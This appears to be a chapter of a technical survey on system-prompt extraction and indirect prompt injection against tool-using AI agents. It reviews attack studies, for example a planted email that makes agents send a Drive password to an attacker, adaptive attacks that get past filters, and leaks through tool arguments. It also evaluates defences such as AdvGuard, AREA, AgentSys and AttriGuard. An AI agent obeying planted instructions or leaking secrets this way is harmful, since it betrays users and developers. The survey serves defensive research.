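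Testers tend to focus on collecting attack texts. These results suggest that trying more user tasks may reveal more, although each task in InjecAgent used a different tool, which could explain part of the difference. Attacks succeeded more often when the tool returned free text, such as a social media post, than when it returned something narrow, such as the name of a calendar event. Zhan and colleagues think an instruction is harder to distinguish from the surrounding text in a field that could contain anything.

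### Combinations of tools

Some attacks need two tools, one that brings in the attacker's text and another that holds the secret. In *Whispers in the Machine*, Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024) tested such combinations on ten agents built from six open-weight models. The agents had access to email, notes, a calendar and cloud storage. In the main experiments, the researchers put a secret key in a tool rather than in the system prompt, which only told the agent to keep confidential information to itself.

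They set up 20 scenarios, four with a single tool and 16 that varied which tool carried the attacker's text and which held the key. In each scenario, they made 100 attempts on every agent, spread over 14 attack techniques, or about seven attempts per technique. A technique that worked 5% of the time in a scenario would have failed all seven attempts 70% of the time.

Each of the ten agents leaked the key under at least one attack. A plain demand for the key worked in 1% to 7% of attempts on most models and in 39% on Llama 3.1 70B. The attack techniques multiplied these rates by 1.3 to 8.

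The average hides large differences between tools, which an earlier version of the paper reports separately. In these tests, the attacker was the user and the agent had only one tool. An agent running a version of Qwen 2.5 72B trained to use tools leaked the key in 61 of 100 attempts when the key was in cloud storage and 47 when it was in the calendar, but only 7 when it was in email and 6 when it was in the notes. With Llama 3.1 70B, the agent leaked the key most often when it was in email, in 72 of 100 attempts. A tester who checked Qwen with only email and notes would have thought it fairly safe. If they then skipped email when testing Llama, they would have missed its weakest point.

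When the attacker's text arrived through one tool and the agent had to take the key from another, the average rates fell from 63% to 28% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 30% to 2% for Qwen. This is only weakly reassuring, because the attacker no longer wrote the user's message, which may explain part of the fall. The attack also required the agent to operate two tools correctly, and a more capable agent would make fewer mistakes in doing so.

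One combination can also be far more dangerous than the average. Evertz and colleagues connected Llama 3.1 8B and 70B to real Gmail and Google Drive accounts and put a malicious email in the inbox. When the user asked for a summary of the latest email, the agents fetched a password from a file in Drive and emailed it to the attacker. The attack worked in 99% of attempts, and the only two failures were tool-use errors.

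In one control experiment, Evertz and colleagues put the secret in the system prompt and gave the models no tools. The 14 techniques, sent as user messages, obtained the secret from Llama 3.1 8B in 14.6% of attempts and from the 70B model in 22.4%. When the secret was in a single tool instead, the rates rose to 20.3% and 63.0%. The researchers conclude that connecting tools makes agents leak more.

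That conclusion doesn't follow for system prompts. The researchers gave the model a tool and moved the secret into it at the same time, and an agent that can open files is supposed to report their contents. The agent may protect its instructions better than it protects a file. To find out whether tools make a system prompt easier to extract, a tester would have to leave the secret in the prompt and connect the tools.

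### The same agent with another model

In early 2026, the developer Lucas Valbuena tested the agent OpenClaw with ZeroLeaks, a program that checks for prompt extraction and prompt injection. The Decoder reported the results in *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) and Moltbook let attackers walk through the front door*. OpenClaw scored 2 out of 100 with Gemini 3 Pro, 4 with Codex 5.1 Max and 39 with Opus 4.5. With Gemini, the extraction rate was 84%, and the first attempt exposed the full system prompt. Valbuena warned that anyone who could talk to an OpenClaw agent could also get its tool settings and memory files.

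This was one developer's run, and the article doesn't mention any repeats. It also doesn't explain how ZeroLeaks calculates its score or whether Valbuena compared the recovered text with the original. The two-point gap between Gemini and Codex could easily be chance. The gap between those two and Opus is harder to dismiss, because all three were tested with the same agent. Newer models have replaced all three, so the scores are mainly useful as a warning against testing an agent with one model and assuming the result holds for others.

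The harness can change the result too. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes attempts to make coding agents use software packages that don't exist. The researchers ran the same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, in several harnesses. The attack succeeded in more than 65% of cases in OpenHands and Kilo Code, and about 83% in Aider. An agent's coding ability predicted little about how well it resisted. In the ToolLeak experiments, GPT-5 disclosed instructions in Cline but not in Cursor.

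A tester therefore can't measure the model and the harness separately and combine the results. Three models in four harnesses make 12 pairs, and running the 10,000-run plan on each pair would take 120,000 runs. The results would also start going out of date as soon as a vendor updated a model or harness.

### Attackers who adapt

Most benchmarks send every agent the same texts, while an attacker can see which texts fail and rewrite them, or keep trying until one works. Developers can also train their filters on the texts in a public benchmark, and their agents can then score well on it without being much better protected against new texts.

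*AutoDojo* (2026) compared the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for agents, with attacks that a language model revised for each target. PIGuard, a prompt injection filter, stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the revised attacks got past it in 28.0% of cases. The original attack texts in the InjecAgent tests almost never worked on newer models, but *IterInject* reports success rates of 33% to 90% after revision.

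*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that attacks adapted to the target succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against defences that did well on fixed tests. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen for being vulnerable. The adaptive attacks might succeed in a much smaller share of the full set.

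None of these experiments tested system prompt extraction. The JustAsk tests did, and in them adapting helped mainly when the attacker could make several attempts.

Any report of a success rate should therefore include the number of attempts. *AutoPI* (2026) recommends this and gives its own results for different numbers of attempts. If an attack works in 0.5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. With 1,000 attempts, the chance is over 99%, yet a developer could still truthfully advertise the 0.5%.

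Developers don't always publish enough data for this calculation. VentureBeat compared companies' disclosures about some of their models. OpenAI gave prompt injection scores for GPT-5.2, but did not break them down by where the attack entered or show how the rate changed with repeated attempts. Google reported that Gemini 3 had improved on earlier models, but did not give absolute success rates.

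### What testers can automate

A computer can do most of the repetitive work, such as putting each text in each position, running the agent, restoring the starting conditions and searching the records for a planted code. It can also run the user's tasks without an attack to find out which texts the agent reads. Guo and colleagues ran each of their coding tasks three times this way and kept only the files that the agent opened every time. This method helps testers avoid wasting runs on text that the agent never sees, but it may drop files that the agent opens only occasionally.

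Software can also search for better attacks. Chen and colleagues built an attacking agent with more than 200 strategies. It changes the attack's text and position, and learns from failed attempts. The platform checks whether an attack worked by inspecting the simulated applications, for example to see whether an unauthorised payment went through, so the result doesn't depend on the target agent's replies to the user.

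Chen and colleagues still had to design the checks by hand and review the attacks that the software produced. Seventeen specialists spent more than 16,000 hours on the project over 20 months, and the team used $120,000 worth of paid model access. The project included more than 50 simulated environments, so testing a single product would take much less time and money, but few small companies could run even a modest version after every update.

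Test cases written by a model also need checking. When Zhan and colleagues had GPT-4 write attacker instructions for InjecAgent, about 30% lacked details that the tool required. One told the agent to sell Bitcoin without giving the currency to sell it for, so the agent would have had to ask. Without manual corrections, these cases would have made agents look safer than they were. Guo and colleagues found that even advanced models could not reliably pick the most effective place to inject text, so a tester who lets a model decide where to attack may miss the weakest spot.

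For prompt extraction, testers also have to list the sinks to search and, if they can, supply the real prompt for comparison. They also need to check that an automated attack worked properly before treating its failure as evidence that a defence works. *RAISED* (2026) describes an attempt to test a defence with PISmith, a program that improves its attacks by learning from those that succeed. Against most of the protected models, none of its early attempts succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from and never improved. *RAISED* does not count this as evidence that the models could withstand an adaptive attacker, and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

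## What reduces extraction, and whether the prompt should be secret

Developers can defend against extraction in the system prompt itself and when a user's message arrives, the agent replies, a tool returns text, or the agent calls a tool. Researchers have tested chat defences against prompt extraction, but they have tested the newer tool defences against hijacked actions, such as sending an email the user never asked for. Those results are therefore weaker evidence of how well the tool defences protect hidden instructions. Each defence also leaves some routes open, which is one reason some people argue that developers shouldn't rely on keeping the prompt secret.

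### Screening the user's messages

The detector that Nayan and colleagues built, AdvGuard, reads only what the user types. It works in three stages:

1. A small classifier scores each message from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to an extraction attempt. AdvGuard can block a message that scores above 0.8.
2. AdvGuard links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough. An attacker who keeps rewording the same request builds up a cluster of linked messages, and AdvGuard picks out clusters whose total similarity is unusually high.
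3. A small neural network looks at the pattern of links in those clusters to tell an attack from ordinary repetition, such as a user revising an essay. If it finds an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

The researchers mixed messages from four known attack methods into five collections of harmless ones, at a ratio of one to nine. AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the hostile messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. Its advantage was largest against LeakAgent, a program trained to write extraction requests. AdvGuard caught at least 94% of those requests, compared with about 71% for the open-source LLM Guard and about 35% for Meta's PromptGuard.

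They also placed AdvGuard between four open models and two attack programs that learn from earlier replies. The programs recovered an exact copy of the prompt in 73% to 95% of cases without a defence, and in at most 1% with AdvGuard. The models were small, and one was GPT-2, from 2019.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 3.4%, most alarms can be false, because real users rarely attack. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 messages to the bicycle shop are hostile. Even if AdvGuard caught all of them, it would also flag about 3,400 innocent ones, so only about 3 in 100 alarms would be real. The rate was below 1% in most of the tests, which would mean far fewer false alarms. But a customer wrongly flagged at the third stage still loses the whole session.

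The second and third stages start only when a cluster contains 30 messages. Most of the models that Zheng and colleagues attacked with JustAsk responded to a single request, and their agent could make at most 20 attempts. Only the classifier would check an attack that short. On its own, it caught 69% of hostile messages in one set of tests and at least 95% in another. The test messages were all in English, but more than half of the successful attempts in Serpa and colleagues' audit involved switching to another language. An attacker can also spread messages over several accounts or put the request in a tool.

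### Secrecy orders in real applications

The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the system prompt that tells the model to keep its instructions private. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how often applications leak with and without further protection. They sent a set of extraction requests to 200 applications on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze, and repeated every request ten times.

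The researchers counted leaks in 1,064 of the 1,200 applications, or 89%, with rates from 81% to 93.5% across platforms. Where they could reach the developer, they asked for confirmation. Otherwise, they counted a leak if at least seven of the ten replies agreed in content and two researchers, working separately, both accepted it. A false prompt that the model produced consistently could also pass this second check, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

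About 52% of the leaked prompts contained an order to keep them secret. This alone doesn't show that such orders are useless, since nobody could read the prompts of the 136 applications that held out. But the figures do set a limit on how much the orders helped. In the best case for them, all 136 contained one:

leak rate with a secrecy order = 553 ÷ (553 + 136) = 80%

At least four in five of the applications instructed to keep their prompts secret leaked them anyway. In JustAsk's tests, a long warning that described the attacks reduced the recovered text's similarity to the original prompt by only 18.4%.

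### Stronger prompts and checks on the reply

Yang and colleagues then compared seven existing defences on small open models, using 50 realistic system prompts, 200 extraction requests per model and about 5,000 ordinary questions. A language model graded, from 1 to 10, how much of the prompt each reply revealed and how well the application answered ordinary questions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, including those for a plain instruction to keep the prompt secret and for the researchers' own defence, AREA.

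| Defence | What it does | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy order | Tells the model not to disclose the prompt | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| Four older wording defences | Add protective text to the prompt | 5.63 to 7.09 | 7.13 to 7.59 |
| PromptKeeper | Tests each reply for signs of a leak and replaces suspicious ones | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation | Replaces the prompt with learned numbers | 1.12 | 5.34 |
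| SysVec | Replaces the prompt with signals inside the model | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA | Keeps the prompt and strengthens the secrecy order | 1.40 | 7.13 |

PromptObfuscation and SysVec nearly eliminated the leak because the model no longer had a readable prompt to copy, but they made the applications noticeably worse at their tasks. PromptKeeper made the answers worse and still let much of the prompt leak.

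Nayan and colleagues got a very different result for PromptKeeper than Yang and colleagues did. In Nayan's tests, attackers got a reply containing the whole prompt word for word in at most 3% of cases when PromptKeeper was on, slightly less often than with AdvGuard. The two studies used different models and attacks, and Yang and colleagues' grader also gave credit for partial disclosure. A developer choosing a defence therefore can't rely on either figure alone.

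A simpler check deletes any part of a reply that overlaps with the prompt. In Nayan and colleagues' tests, it reduced complete verbatim leaks to between 9% and 33%, but the attackers' text still scored 0.33 to 0.63 for semantic similarity to the original. A reply check also misses text that leaves through a form field or tool argument, unless the developer applies it there too.

### How AREA strengthens a secrecy order

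When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much that token influences the result. Yang and colleagues measured how the model divided its attention between the secrecy order and the attacker's message:

share for the secrecy order = attention to the order ÷ (attention to the order + attention to the attacker's message)

The share tended to be lower in successful attacks than in failed ones, starting with the first token of the reply. The attacker's message started with a slight advantage, probably because the model was answering it, and the calculation that turns raw scores into attention weights magnified that advantage.

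AREA inserts a short series of learned numbers, called a soft prompt, right after the secrecy order. The soft prompt is trained to draw the model's attention to the order, make the model give a fixed refusal when someone tries to extract the prompt, and leave its answers to ordinary questions unchanged. Training takes about nine minutes per system prompt on one powerful graphics processor. AREA's success fits the attention explanation but doesn't prove it, because AREA was also trained directly to refuse.

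Yang and colleagues tested AREA against attackers who knew how it worked. Requests designed to distract the model, or to get the prompt out in encoded form, scored between 1.00 and 1.34 for leakage, compared with 6.09 to 7.54 without a defence. AREA did worse when the researchers compared every attempt with the real prompt and kept the closest ones. After 90 rounds, semantic similarity reached about 0.67, mostly through paraphrases. A real attacker couldn't make that comparison, so this result is an upper limit for the attack they tried.

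Developers who rent a model through an API generally can't train a soft prompt, because that requires access to the model's internals. The provider would have to train it for them, and retrain it whenever they changed the prompt. The researchers scored the model's replies. If the model is less likely to refuse disclosure when filling in a tool's fields, as the ToolLeak results suggest, AREA might protect the chat much better than the tool arguments.

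### Cleaning what tools return

The next three defences deal with text planted in tool returns. All three studies used AgentDojo, which simulates workplaces where an agent handles email, payments and travel. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the planted text was made to look like an important message, and how many ordinary tasks the agents completed without an attack. The studies used different models and slightly different sets of cases, so each defence is best compared with the undefended agent in the same study.

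| Defence | Model | Attacks that succeeded: before → after | Ordinary tasks completed: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool result parsing | gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% → 0.5% | 62% → 48% |
| Tool result parsing | Qwen3-32B | 29.8% → 0.1% | 84% → 45% |
| AgentSys | GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% → 0.8% | 64% → 64% |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.0% → 0% | 58% → 67% |
| AttriGuard | Llama 3.3 70B | 22.1% → 0% | 60% → 54% |

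In these tests, an attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's task. None of the three studies measured whether the agent disclosed its system prompt.

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) observe in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* that tools usually return more than the agent needs. With their method, before the bicycle shop's agent calls the weather tool, a model would write down what data it expects, in what format and within what limits, such as the time of day when rain begins. When the tool responds, a model extracts only that item. A planted request for the agent's instructions isn't a time of day, so the model should leave it out.

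This doesn't work when the agent needs a long text, such as an email to summarise. For such cases, Yu and colleagues first show the text to a model and see whether it responds by calling a tool. If it does, they have the model remove the part that triggered the call.

Together, the two steps reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Qwen3-32B completed from 84% to 45%, often because the model removed information it needed. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that the defence misses false data in the right format, such as an attacker's email address presented as a doctor's. The second step would also let through planted text that asks the agent to mention its instructions in the summary, because that text triggers no tool call.

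### Keeping outside text away from the main agent

Yu and colleagues clean a tool's output before the agent reads it. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the raw output to a separate worker agent. The main agent specifies which fields it needs before it sees any of the output. The worker fills in those fields and returns them, and the main agent never receives the original text.

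This also keeps planted text from staying in the context. An instruction that arrives early has more chances to influence the agent. In tasks with four tool calls and no defence, attacks succeeded 61% of the time when they began with the first tool return and 15% when they began with the second.

AgentSys adds two further protections. When a worker requests an action with outside effects, such as sending a message, a second model checks the request against the user's task. If the second model rejects the request, a third removes anything resembling an instruction from the tool's output and the worker tries again. Separation alone cut the attack success rate from 30.7% to 2.2%, though the agent then completed only 56% of ordinary tasks. The two further protections without separation cut the rate only to 8.6%.

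The design has an advantage against prompt extraction that Wen and colleagues didn't test. The worker doesn't receive the main agent's conversation or the user's request. If the developer also keeps the hidden instructions out of the worker's context, text planted in a tool return reaches a model that doesn't have them.

Some planted text can still reach the main agent, since a free-text field, such as a hotel's description, can hold an instruction. The main agent checks only that the worker's answer is valid JSON, not that it contains exactly the requested fields. The check on actions with outside effects covers only workers' calls, so the main agent would call a malicious tool unchecked. That tool's description also sits in the main agent's context, so ToolLeak and ContextLeak would remain possible.

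### Asking why the agent made a call

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, leave the outside text in place and examine the tool calls that follow. They want to know whether the agent would have made the same call if the text had supplied facts but given no orders. They define the text's "control effect" on a call as:

control effect = ln(probability of the call with the original text) − ln(probability with the text's orders neutralised)

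If a planted message raises the chance that the agent emails a stranger from 1% to 90%, the control effect is ln(0.90 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 4.5. If the user asked for the email and the message only raises the chance from 90% to 95%, the effect is ln(0.95 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 0.05.

Commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard runs the agent a second time with the same user request and earlier actions, but with tool returns that another model has rewritten. This rewriting turns code-like structures into plain sentences and direct commands into reports of what the text states. In the strictest setting, it also weakens claims that some action is necessary. If the second run produces the same call, AttriGuard allows the original. If the tool is the same but its arguments differ, a language model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. AttriGuard blocks any call to a tool that the second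 run didn't use.

He and colleagues also gave an attacking program full knowledge of AttriGuard and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It succeeded in 6.6% of the cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.8% with Llama 3.3 70B. The three other defences they tested on Gemini failed in 30% to 82% of cases. Every successful attack on AttriGuard got the agent to visit a website that could plausibly have helped with the user's task.

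The second run increased the average time per task from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini. With Llama, AttriGuard also blocked some legitimate calls in long travel-booking tasks.

AttriGuard would probably stop a planted instruction to email the bicycle shop's rules to a stranger, since the second run would have no reason to send the email. It offers less against the other routes:

- **Chat replies:** He and colleagues exclude attacks that only change what the agent writes, so a rule disclosed in the reply falls outside the defence.
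- **Tool descriptions:** AttriGuard rewrites what tools return, not how their authors describe them. If a description calls for the agent's instructions, both runs see the same request and may fill in the field alike.
- **Users who attack:** In ToolLeak, the user asks for the call, so it does stem from the user's request.

Developers also cannot count on catching such descriptions before installation, because the detectors that Jia and colleagues tested on ContextLeak missed at least 97% of its malicious tools.

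### Limiting what an argument can hold

A harness can also restrict a tool call's arguments regardless of why the call was made. Xie and colleagues list five conditions for ToolLeak, including that a field can hold useful text and that nothing removes hidden text on the way. A developer can prevent the attack by breaking either condition. Neither their study nor Jia and colleagues' tested such limits, so the argument for them is based on how tool calls work.

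Bounded fields are the most dependable limit because the harness can enforce them without judging what a text means. If the weather tool's place field accepts only 300 town names, each call can carry at most log₂ 300, or about 8 bits. Serpa and colleagues' random 16-character code contains about 95 bits, so an attacker would need at least 12 calls to extract it and would have to get the model to encode it as a series of towns. A whole system prompt would take hundreds of calls. However, search tools, email tools and most coding tools need free text, so a general-purpose agent can apply this limit to only some of its fields.

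The harness could also reject parameters that a tool doesn't use, such as the extra field in HiddenLayer's addition tool. This requires inspecting the tool's code, which is impossible when the tool runs on its author's server. Even when the code is available, a hostile author could get around the rule by having it do something trivial with the field, such as counting its characters.

Redaction means comparing each argument with the system prompt and removing anything that matches. It should stop plain copies with little overhead. It would miss translations and paraphrases, as well as encoded text like the Base64 in Praetorian's test, unless the harness decoded it first. Redaction can also remove text the agent needs to send, such as cancellation rules that the bicycle shop's agent copies from its prompt into an email to a customer.

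### The case against secrecy

OWASP included system prompt leakage in its 2025 list of the ten leading risks for LLM applications, but it also advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. These positions are compatible because a leak is dangerous if the prompt contains a password or is the only thing that stops a user from seeing someone else's data. Developers should therefore store passwords and enforce access restrictions outside the prompt.

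Yang and colleagues' survey supports this advice. About 1.6% of the leaked prompts, or roughly 17 applications, contained access credentials such as API keys. One popular travel planner had its key for the map service Amap in the prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the key at the developer's expense. The developer could have stored the key in the software that calls the map service, since the model didn't need it.

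The bicycle shop could treat its 20% limit the same way. If the booking software rejects any discount above 20%, a customer who learns the rule can't get more than the shop was willing to give. But the shop also wanted to hide from customers that complaining earns a discount, and the software limit doesn't help with that. To hide it, the shop would have to take the rule out of the prompt, for example by using a tool that applies the rule to each case and returns only the discount the agent may offer.

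### Commercial value and later attacks

Many developers can't move their instructions out of the prompt so easily, because the instructions are the product. Yang and colleagues call system prompts a critical form of intellectual property, and every leaked prompt in their survey described the application's tasks and rules. They infer that an attacker could use these details to clone the application, but acknowledge that their scores don't measure how useful a leaked prompt would be for cloning. The value of a leaked prompt must vary a great deal, since many of the website chatbots that Kaya and colleagues examined used a stock template.

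The platforms don't agree on how serious a leak is. Alibaba and Baidu classed the reported leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. The other four platforms acknowledged the reports without assigning a severity. OpenAI states in its published policy that model safety problems don't fit well in a programme that pays for individual bugs.

Yang and colleagues cite two cases as evidence that a leak can lead to worse attacks. In the first, attackers could use details from the leaked prompt of the coding agent Windsurf to misuse a tool for reading web addresses and obtain private configuration files, which often hold passwords. The second case is CVE-2024-5184, an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Crafted prompts could make an email assistant reveal its system prompt and bypass limits on what it was allowed to do.

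Neither case shows that secrecy would have been an adequate defence. Windsurf's tool lacked sufficient protection, and an attacker might have found it without the prompt. In the email assistant, the leak and the bypass both came from crafted prompts, so the same weakness may have allowed both, without the leak contributing to the bypass.

*QueryIPI* provides better evidence that a leak helps attackers. Its attacks on simulated coding agents succeeded far more often with the internal prompt than without it. Secrecy can therefore make an attack harder, but one successful extraction is enough to make a mass-market product's instructions public. A developer who depends on secrecy then loses that protection and may not notice.

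### What a published prompt leaves hidden

Some developers, including xAI, Google and OpenAI, have published the prompts of some of their products. Publishing a prompt removes the reason to extract it, but the developer then has to assume attackers have read it.

A published base prompt is often only part of what the model reads. The harness may add tool definitions, retrieved documents, saved details about the user, and instructions for a particular version of the product. A published copy can also go out of date.

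Businesses that build on an agent with a published base prompt still add their own instructions. If the bicycle shop used such an agent, its discount rule would remain hidden in the text the shop added. The same context would also contain customers' messages, which a malicious tool could collect even if the shop published every rule it had written.
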